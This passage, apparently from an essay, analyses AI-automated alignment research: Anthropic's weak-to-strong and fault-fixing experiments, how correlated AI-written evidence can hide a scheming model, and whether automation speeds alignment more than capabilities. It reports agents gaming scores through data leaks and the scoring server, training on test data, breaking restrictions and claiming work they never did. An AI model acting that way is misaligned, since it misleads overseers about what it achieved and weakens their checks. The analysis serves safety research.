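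The better evidence comes from tasks the agents hadn't practised on. The researchers applied the best method from the chat task to two others. Its PGR was 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code. Anthropic says the code score was still double the human baseline. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

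Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic production model. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly by comparing the label with the student's own first guess, and then corrects the labels. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that their way of getting the model's first guesses was too crude. In the full write-up, this method had scored 0.78 on the chat task, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective. The method that scored 0.97 has apparently not been tested on a production model.

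The agents also repeatedly tried to game the score. Some found patterns in the data that gave away the right answers without any teaching. Others kept the lucky runs, or used the scoring server to learn things they weren't supposed to know. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can train language models, reports similar behavior. Some agents trained on the test data, and some broke explicit restrictions after the instructions had dropped out of their context.

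Wen and colleagues caught the tricks they describe and disqualified the results. They also report that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than inventing such ideas would have. That supports an old claim by Leike, one of the five people behind the experiment, that evaluation is easier than generation. But this was a favourable case, because the problem had a single number to improve and the researchers knew what an honest solution would look like. They expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard for people to verify.

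### Ten faults with public tests

The study Chen and colleagues published in August was more practical. It covered ten faults that AI models really have, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), inventing facts, seeking power and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each fault, five agents worked side by side for up to 48 hours, trying to improve a small open model on three to five public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, compared with 53% under an ordinary average.

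The design closed several of the loopholes from April. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and never saw the test questions. Before each attempt, they had to write a short paper describing the method, and they couldn't change it after seeing the result. A monitor read their code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions didn't count.

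The researchers used two further checks to see whether the improvements were real: a benchmark they kept hidden from the agents, and Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The methods reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the Petri audits, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had practised on. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests, so the methods' success depended partly on the broad set of tests that people had provided.

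This is much stronger evidence than the April result, because the methods passed tests that the agents hadn't been trying to pass. But most of the methods weren't new. 98% of the sycophancy methods used one published technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents improved known ideas through many rounds of trial and error, which is also much of what human engineers do.

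The comparison with people needs some care. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150.

But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both made the model safer and left its other abilities intact. A researcher might well have fixed those problems after seeing one result. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of their proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than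 the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see these results as a case for dividing the work, with people building the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods and people refining them. They don't treat any of the results as a direct comparison.

A smaller trial in the same study most closely resembled how companies hope to use automated researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the safety gap, using about 2,400 examples. Anthropic's full training closed 72% of the gap in the released version of Opus 4.8.

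That is an impressive result for two and a half days' work. The two models were very close in ability, though, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many capability tests, and the early version had already received some training with alignment in mind. Petri provided both the score the agent was trying to raise and the comparison with the released model, so this trial lacked the independent check that the rest of the study had.

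The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), a lower rate than one might expect after April. In most of these runs, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In the others, it imitated the benchmarks too closely or misdescribed something that the rules forbade. Only one of the 39 runs reached the top three for the fault it addressed.

The figure is a rate of detected cheating, and the agents were built from the same model that checked them for it, Opus 4.8. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to state its intentions in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

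Anthropic announced the study on August 28 under the headline "Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures". The later version of the paper drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. In Anthropic's first version, the researchers also wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. They later wrote instead that the evaluations are chosen in advance, which is more accurate because fallible humans choose the benchmarks.

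### Honest research that misleads

A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to use needs more than better results on ten kinds of test. The developer also needs an overall assessment of how likely the model is to be scheming, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that automating the research could make such assessments dangerously misleading.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents working in good faith will produce an assessment that looks excellent, and that the developer will then deploy a misaligned model, confident that it's safe. Their argument doesn't include sabotage by the agents or the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model. If the research fails openly, the developer at least knows that it has failed.

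They first distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as writing a proof that others can check, has a clear test of success. On a fuzzy task, reasonable experts may disagree about whether the result is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is hard to write down a rule for recognising one.

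A hard-to-supervise task has no clear test of success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed, meaning that reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Adding reviewers would cancel out most mistakes if each reviewer made different ones, but when they share a mistake, adding more only makes the developer more confident in it.

Interpreting a safety test is a task of this kind. Since nobody can safely run the decisive test, researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on models they have deliberately misaligned, and readings of a model's internal activity. A model that gives honest answers in 98% of tests may be honest, or it may be good at recognising tests. Somebody has to judge how well the result predicts the model's behaviour when the stakes are real.

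Scientists have often held mistaken views and later corrected them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment was strong evidence against it, and Einstein's special relativity made it unnecessary in 1905. Being wrong about the aether for decades did no serious harm, but researchers may discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after a misaligned model is in use.

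All of this would be true if people did the research alone. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-made research should be harder to spot:

- Developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of. Training removes the mistakes that judges notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test can see the name.
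- Copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots.
- Agents can write so many papers that reviewers have to hurry, and nobody can keep track of how all the results depend on one another.
- A method for aligning superintelligence might rest on arguments that people can't follow at all.

The fourth reason is already a practical problem. The agents in Chen's study produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to inspect by rerunning them, so the researchers had the agents write short papers. The last reason is speculative. The first seems right, but its importance depends on how much of an agent's training comes from human approval and how much from tests with definite answers.

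Plenty of evidence shows that AI agents can write convincing papers that are wrong. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine leading agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't or gave figures that contradicted its own records. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, though GPT-6 Astra also did the judging.

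These papers fit the warning in that they looked sound but weren't. However, a judge that could compare them with the agents' records found the faults. Bowkis and colleagues predict errors that such a judge would miss, and examples are hard to collect because the errors are hard to detect.

AI can help with the checking too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best one caught 71, and together they caught 93. That is encouraging, although Litvak didn't count false alarms. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. A safety assessment could easily fail in the same way, by leaving out a test nobody thought of running.

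### From Agent N to Agent N+1

Developers won't hand over these judgements all at once. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the early stages, agents will run experiments and search for misbehaviour while people choose the measures and put together the safety assessments. The Anthropic experiments belong to this stage, because people invented the "performance gap recovered" measure and picked the benchmarks, and the agents only tried to raise the scores.

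Even at this stage, agents make many small judgements. An agent that looks for bad behaviour in a model has to decide what counts as bad, which situations to try and what to include in its report. People who rely on the report also rely on those decisions, often without knowing that the agent made them.

Later, the agents would invent the measures, choose the lines of research and write a growing share of each assessment. People would oversee them much as a funding body oversees the laboratories it pays for, by reading their reports. Suppose Agent N invents a measure of honesty with a subtle flaw. Other copies of Agent N develop training methods that score well on it, and use the scores as evidence that Agent N+1 is honest. The same flaw has now affected both Agent N+1's training and the evidence about it, so the scores can look good even if Agent N+1 is not honest. Agent N+1 then starts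 work on its own successor.

Keeping the steps between agents small makes it more likely that Agent N can understand Agent N+1, but if both agents misjudge something in the same way, the mistake may still go unnoticed.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. Their example has no numbers, but invented ones show how much this shared reliance can affect the assessment.

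Suppose that before any research, there is a 50% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. Agent N then writes ten papers, each using a different test. Each test always gives a reassuring result if Agent N+1 is not scheming, and does so one time in three if it is. Each reassuring paper therefore favours "not scheming" by 3 to 1.

All ten papers are reassuring. If they are independent, the odds that the model isn't scheming are 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1. That puts the risk of scheming at about 0.002%, which most people would be happy with.

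Now suppose that all ten tests depend on one theory, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the tests give reassuring results whether or not the model is scheming. Imagine 2,000 equally likely cases, with a scheming model in half of them. The table shows how many of these cases have reassuring results from all ten tests.

| | Model is safe | Model is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Theory is true | 900 | fewer than 1 |
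| Theory is false | 100 | 100 |

That makes about 1,100 cases with ten reassuring papers, and the model is scheming in 100 of them. The risk is about 9%, more than five thousand times the first estimate. No agent lied, and each paper correctly reported the strength of its own evidence.

Even a hundred papers of the same kind would leave the risk at 9%, because they would all fail together if the theory were false. By contrast, one piece of work that cut the chance of the theory being false from 10% to 1% would bring the risk down to about 1%. Two independent papers would have given nearly as much assurance as these ten. People running an automated programme will be tempted to offer the hundred papers because it can produce them easily, but a sensible reviewer would ask for the work on the theory.

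This kind of mistake has done great damage before. A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' summary of their paper gives the example of the models banks used to price bundles of mortgages before 2008. The banks had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how likely mortgages were to default together, and the models worked well until prices fell.

AI systems show signs of sharing assumptions in practice. When Wen and colleagues didn't give their nine agents different starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In a study that Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight AI models from different families review conference papers. The panel matched independent human ratings about as well as two and a half to three human reviewers would. Litvak's reviewers overlapped less, which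 is why pooling them worked so well. Using several different models would presumably help with alignment research too, but it doesn't correct an assumption that the whole field shares.

Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same tool for reading a model's internal activity, but others are noticed only when they turn out to be false. For example, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, all the papers that had assumed this was impossible would lose their value at once.

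A developer could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers so that people have fewer connections to consider, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice. Safety engineers also draw diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These diagrams are useful, but they can include only the connections that somebody has noticed.

### Replies to the argument

Chen and colleagues reply that their experiment avoids the problem. They agree that an automated researcher can be dangerous when flawed human judgement decides what counts as success, so they chose faults that have benchmarks. On a benchmark, a bad method gets a bad score however persuasively an agent describes it.

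This is a good defence of the work they did, but it doesn't cover the whole job of alignment. Somebody still has to decide which faults matter, whether a benchmark captures them, and whether a model that does well on every benchmark is safe. Chen's division of labour leaves those questions to people. That seems right for now, though people may find the questions harder as models become more capable and their faults less familiar.

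Anthropic's more ambitious reply is that work people can check might help them with work they can't. Suppose agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects. Researchers could then use it, with people as the weak teachers, to train agents to judge fuzzy questions better than those people could, such as whether a research project is worth doing. This possibility is one reason Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its first experiment, and it fits Carlsmith's proposal to automate empirical research first.

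Researchers can't easily tell whether a method has worked. To calculate performance gap recovered, they need the true answers, which aren't available for hard-to-supervise tasks. They have to trust that a method that succeeds where the answers are known will also succeed where they aren't. In April the agents' best method carried over almost completely to mathematics but only half as well to code, and another of their methods barely improved a production model. All of these tests used tasks with known answers. Later methods may well transfer better, as Chen's did, but the April results are a reason not to assume they will.

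Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem for training in general. Researchers want an agent that can design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They can't easily grade such experiments, so they might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that the skill carries over. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent may only have learned to predict the results of bad tests.

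They are also cautious about methods that break a hard question into easier ones. In AI debate, for example, two AIs argue over a claim until they reach a small point that a person can decide. This works well for a chain of deductions, where one wrong step invalidates the argument. A safety assessment relies on many pieces of partial evidence instead. Some of the small questions will still be matters of opinion, such as how much people can learn about Agent N+1 from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. The answers will be probabilities that depend on one another, and someone will have to combine them correctly. Breaking the question up is still worthwhile if people judge the pieces better than the whole, but nobody knows yet whether they do for alignment.

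Another commenter on the paper thinks it overstates the risk of overconfidence, because people discount work from sources they don't fully trust. If a company has a million AI-written papers and knows that an unknown number are bad, it won't give them the weight of a million human papers, and may give them only the weight of a few thousand. On this view the main problem is wasted effort, because the company ends up with a lot of research and learns little from it.

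That would be a safer way to fail, but discounting each paper separately doesn't work, because the papers are either all sound or all flawed. In the example above, a cautious reader might treat each paper as favouring safety by only 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Ten papers would still give odds of 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and a risk of about 0.1%. The true risk was 9%.

A third commenter, who works on testing robots and other physical AI systems, thinks the hard part is smaller than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field can measure how many of the relevant situations they have tested, and they have methods for finding ones they overlooked. With these methods, many questions about whether a system behaves acceptably would become ordinary checks. The commenter concedes that this does not help with correlated evidence, and thinks the hardest cases are those in which a system behaves differently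 because someone is measuring it. A scheming model would do this, so the remaining problem may be small but is still the main concern of a safety assessment.

Others hope for more than better tests. One reader of the paper imagines AI geniuses building a complete theory of alignment from scratch, doing centuries of human work in years. Such a theory would help a great deal, because people could rely on an argument instead of a lot of correlated evidence. But they would still have to check the argument. Unless they could turn it into a proof or test its predictions safely, they would be judging conceptual research more difficult than any produced before.

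### Testing the harder work

Neither of Anthropic's experiments asked an agent to judge whether a model was scheming, or to combine evidence into an overall safety assessment. Chen and colleagues also list easier questions they didn't test, including whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks and whether their methods damaged abilities that nobody measured. They studied only faults common enough to have benchmarks, and some faults may be too rare or too new to have one.

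They also point out that the work may slow down. Their training runs were short, so agents could try many ideas. Some faults might appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and an agent would then have to wait days to learn whether each idea had helped.

Researchers can test agents on hard-to-supervise work if somebody else knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that people finished after the model's training data ends. The agent would get the early notes, code and results, and researchers would see whether it reached the conclusions that turned out to be right. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving non-experts AI help with tasks that only an expert can judge, much as in Carlsmith's string theory test.

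Chen and colleagues propose testing the step from one generation of AI to the next by training a forecasting model on past generations. The model would predict which new faults the next generation would have, using only what its developer knew beforehand. Developers already have the records needed to check these predictions. Accurate predictions would make it easier to decide what to test for, though the model too would probably miss a fault unlike any earlier one.

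The UK researchers also propose a contest, which would be the most direct test of their warning. One team would tell an agent to hide errors in a large set of research papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of other agents. The organisers would know where every error was, so they could count how many the second team missed and see which kinds of review caught the rest. They could also plant the same assumption in many papers and see whether anyone noticed.

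## Whether automation speeds alignment more than capabilities

Trustworthy alignment research also has to be done in time. The AI systems that do it can also do capabilities research, so automation brings dangerous models closer while helping developers prepare for them. Developers end up better prepared only if automation speeds up alignment research sufficiently more than capabilities research.

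### Two finishing dates

A simple model shows how much more is enough. The time a field needs is

time to finish = work left ÷ (human rate × speed-up)

The human rate is the amount of work people do in a year without AI, and the speed-up is how many times faster the field moves with AI. Suppose alignment needs 20 more years at the human rate, while a dangerous level of capability is 10 years away. All the figures in this model are illustrative.

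Suppose that without AI, dangerous capabilities would take ten years to develop and alignment would take twenty. If AI made both fields ten times as fast, dangerous capabilities would arrive after one year and alignment after two. Speeding up both fields equally would not change the order. Alignment would be solved first only if its speed-up were more than twice as large, because it would take twice as long without AI.

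An equal speed-up still helps somewhat because it shrinks the gap from ten years to one, and a one-year pause in capabilities is much easier to imagine than a ten-year one. But if nobody pauses, the developer faces the dangerous system nine years sooner, with half the alignment work undone, the same share as without AI.

In practice the speed-ups will probably differ, because AI won't help equally with every part of either job. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

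overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does 90% of capabilities work ten times as fast, the field speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. If AI can do only 60% of alignment work at that speed and people must do the rest, alignment speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Dangerous capability then arrives in just under two years and alignment in about nine. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, alignment would speed up only by a factor of 2.5.

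Scarce computing power could make automation speed up alignment more than capabilities. Capabilities researchers have to test many of their ideas on large models, and an AI that comes up with ideas ten times as fast still has to wait for chips to test them on. If AI can speed up only half of capabilities work but 90% of alignment work, alignment could finish first.

| Illustrative case | Capabilities speed-up | Alignment speed-up | Dangerous capability arrives | Alignment finishes |
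|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
| Tenfold help with everything | 10 | 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Tenfold help with 90% of capabilities work, 60% of alignment work | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 years | 9.2 years |
| Tenfold help with 50% of capabilities work, 90% of alignment work | 1.8 | 5.3 | 5.5 years | 3.8 years |

The same kind of limit matters when interpreting the companies' own figures. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, analysed what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer implies about its research. In the discussion of that analysis, a reader considered engineers who spent half their time coding and half on other tasks, in work that always needs both. Even if coding took them no time at all, they could produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI sped up the other tasks too, or that engineers now write a lot of code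 they wouldn't have bothered with before.

The model leaves out several factors. Alignment work may have to be repeated for every generation of AI, and some of it can't begin until there are more capable models to study. The rate of human research also isn't fixed, because a company can speed up alignment research by moving people over from capabilities.

### Whether companies would use the AI for alignment

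AI companies put few of their human researchers on alignment. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety and advocates slowing AI development, expects them to put few of their AI researchers on it too. Companies say they must advance capabilities to stay competitive, and Dickens thinks they will say the same when the first human-level system arrives, since the leader's nearest rival will be at most a few months behind.

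A company could answer that today's models are far from dangerous and that it will change its priorities when they get closer. Dickens would find this easier to believe if companies weren't already behaving recklessly. That's a fair objection, but a bad enough scare can change how a company behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved resources towards safety or security after their incidents in 2026.

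Ryan Greenblatt replied that the share of resources a company spends on alignment might not need to change. If it spends 5% now and still spends 5% when it has human-level AI, its alignment workforce grows more powerful as the problem gets harder. That might be enough for alignment to keep pace, though Greenblatt didn't claim it would be. He guessed that the chance of success keeps rising as a company puts more resources into alignment.

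In the simple model, if alignment's share of research stays constant and automation speeds up both fields equally, alignment and capabilities finish in the same order as they would have without automation. Alignment keeping pace with capabilities should therefore reassure only people who weren't already worried about that order.

But Greenblatt also gave reasons to expect automation to speed up alignment more than capabilities. Alignment research seems to be limited more by a shortage of researchers than by a shortage of chips, so it should benefit more if AI makes research labour plentiful while chips stay scarce. People could also, in principle, do a large part of alignment research as pure theory, whereas it is harder to make a model more capable by theory alone.

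A formula from economics shows how large this advantage could be. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in the search for better algorithms. With the same number of chips, ten times the labour then multiplies progress by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If labour mattered much more in alignment, with an exponent of 0.9 instead of Cotra's 0.5, the same increase would multiply progress by about 7.9. In the simple model, alignment would then finish in 2.5 years and dangerous capability would arrive in 3.2. With an exponent of 0.8, both would take about 3.2 years. The exponents for alignment are guesses, and a small change in them can change which comes first.

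Dickens agreed that 5% might be enough but thought it probably wouldn't be. He also said that Greenblatt's argument fits badly with what the companies say. Anthropic, for example, says it builds frontier models because safety researchers need them for experiments. If that is right, alignment will need more computing power as models grow and will lose much of its advantage. Another participant in the discussion gave an example from interpretability. Anthropic researchers had estimated that finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning every internal pattern that represents a concept, would take much more computing power than training the model had.

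Alignment research varies in how much computing power it needs. The agents in Chen's study needed few chips because they trained small models in short runs. Testing whether their methods still work in the full training of a frontier model would take a great many chips.

Companies might instead fund alignment only as far as misalignment causes them visible problems, without setting a fixed share. Such a company would quickly fix an agent that deleted customers' files, but it would have much less reason to study an agent that behaved perfectly and might stop once it had more power.

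### OpenAI's promised fifth

The best-known attempt to set alignment's share of computing power in advance was OpenAI's pledge to give its Superalignment team a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. That was a fixed amount, so its share of the total would fall as OpenAI bought more chips. If the total had grown tenfold, the pledge would have come to 2% of it.

The team apparently never got close even to that amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen sources, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. The leaders had also never made clear how they would spread the fifth over the four years. When Leike left, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

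OpenAI had four years to keep its promise and might have meant to deliver most of the chips after the first ten months, but it disbanded the team that would have received them. The episode supports Dickens's argument, because the researchers couldn't get the chips they asked for even though OpenAI had publicly named an amount, a team and a deadline.

Companies have retreated from other voluntary commitments too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+.

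Outsiders can't easily check what share of computing power goes to alignment today. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power and says it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. METR had planned to use an assessment in autumn 2026 to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

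Publications are another possible source of evidence. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* describes a project that used a language model to sort the titles of companies' research into safety, capabilities and other work. But this measures only what companies publish, so a company that shares its safety findings and keeps its training methods secret will look more devoted to safety than it is. The companies' lists of research also aren't comparable, because Google DeepMind keeps an index of its papers, while the other companies choose which posts to feature on their websites.

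### Research that belongs to both fields

An auditor with full access to a company's records would still struggle to say which projects were alignment research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a hard case to classify. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. This addresses an alignment problem because it teaches a system something that people recognise but can't easily write down, such as what makes an answer helpful.

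Training with human feedback also made models much more useful, which from a commercial standpoint was a big advance in capabilities. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". He gives human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring as examples. Chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only after advances in capabilities had produced models that reason in writing.

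Alignment and capabilities research share so many discoveries that they may advance at similar speeds. That makes it less likely that capabilities will leave alignment far behind, but also less likely that alignment will outpace capabilities by as much as it needs to if it has further to go. Pachocki seems to have this second risk in mind. He considers GPT-6 Astra much better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that progress in alignment that generalises "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence".

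Alignment and capabilities research overlap only partly. Companies have commercial reasons to stop their agents from obeying malicious instructions hidden in web pages, because customers won't buy agents that do. They have weaker commercial reasons to find out whether a well-behaved model is scheming. And a trick that makes training 10% cheaper does nothing for honesty. A safety budget helps most when it funds alignment research that the market wouldn't pay for. A company could report a large safety budget while spending most of it on work it would have done for its customers anyway.

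### What is easy to measure

Pachocki says that current training algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure capabilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. This probably favours capabilities research, where an agent can often test within hours whether a change to a training method reduces the model's errors or training cost.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. If a model hides its misbehaviour, its safety scores can improve without the model becoming safer.

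Some alignment questions are also dangerous to test. Bowkis and colleagues cite a post arguing that alignment may be harder to automate than capabilities because some alignment tasks are "unsafe to verify". An engineer can let a model try out a repair on a copy of a database, but can't safely find out whether the model would seize power by giving it a real chance to do so.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation is also a problem for capabilities research. Companies want models with good scientific judgement, which is also hard to score, so they will spend heavily on better ways of evaluating research, which alignment researchers can use too. But he cautions that a method reliable enough for ordinary products may not be reliable enough for alignment, where the stakes are higher, and that the better methods may come too late if AI automates capabilities research well before it automates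 the other sciences.

*Automation collapse* argues that if researchers validate AI-made alignment methods by testing them, people will still have to do the safety assurance, and it will take about as much work as it would for methods written by people. A large share of alignment work would then stay at human speed, outside *p* in Amdahl's law. AI tools can help people with assurance, but developers would have to trust the tools.

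Automation has an advantage in capabilities research because progress there is easier to measure, but scarce computing power may favour alignment research. We can't determine by argument which effect is larger, and most of the available evidence is about capabilities.

### How much faster capabilities research has become

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

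The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny cites METR's estimate that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR as finding as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

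Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR also doesn't know how well the result applies to messier work that is hard to grade.

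Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. But METR took no payment and was free to share its main conclusions and to say that there were redactions, so its judgement is still valuable.

The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

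Scarce chips have not yet decisively held capabilities back. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Still, Cotra's calculation suggests that chips already hold back much of the gain from faster algorithmic progress. A model's capability depends on both better algorithms and larger training runs. If each had contributed half of past progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress while training runs grew at their old rate. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

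Labour and chips matter equally in Cotra's formula, so for models to improve two to three times as fast, researchers' labour must speed up by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. On this rough estimate, researchers do about ten days' work each day while models improve only twice as fast.

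If tenfold help doubles the speed of capabilities progress, that would be good news for alignment, provided safety researchers got the same help and needed fewer chips. In the simple model, alignment would then need a speed-up of more than 4, and an exponent of 0.8 would produce a speed-up of 6.3. But METR measured progress in capabilities, so its assessment doesn't show whether anything like this is happening.

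Anthropic's safety policy has a similar gap. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is met when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities progressing at twice their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Neither of the two conditions she lists concerns whether alignment research has sped up as well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the acceleration threshold, based on the progress it expects.

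### The missing half of the comparison

In a paper published in March 2026, Chan and colleagues found little data on the consequences of automating AI research. For example, it was unclear whether AI raised the productivity of safety teams as much as it did for other teams. The experiments at Anthropic have since shown that agents can do some kinds of alignment research very quickly. But Anthropic's researchers introduced their August study by saying that whether automation speeds progress towards aligned AI "is hard to measure".

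Companies' general productivity figures don't help much in judging whether automation speeds alignment more than capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that several internal teams at OpenAI had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now handle much of it, and that the company's researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. That count doesn't separate alignment experiments from capabilities experiments.

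Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to fill the gap:

- Test AI systems on safety research tasks and capabilities research tasks, and compare how fast they improve at each. Most existing tests cover software engineering, so somebody would have to write more for work such as interpretability.
- Run randomised trials in which people with AI, people without it and AI alone attempt the same research tasks. This would give better evidence but costs a lot more.
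- Ask researchers how much AI helps them, and compare the answers from safety teams with those from teams that train new models.

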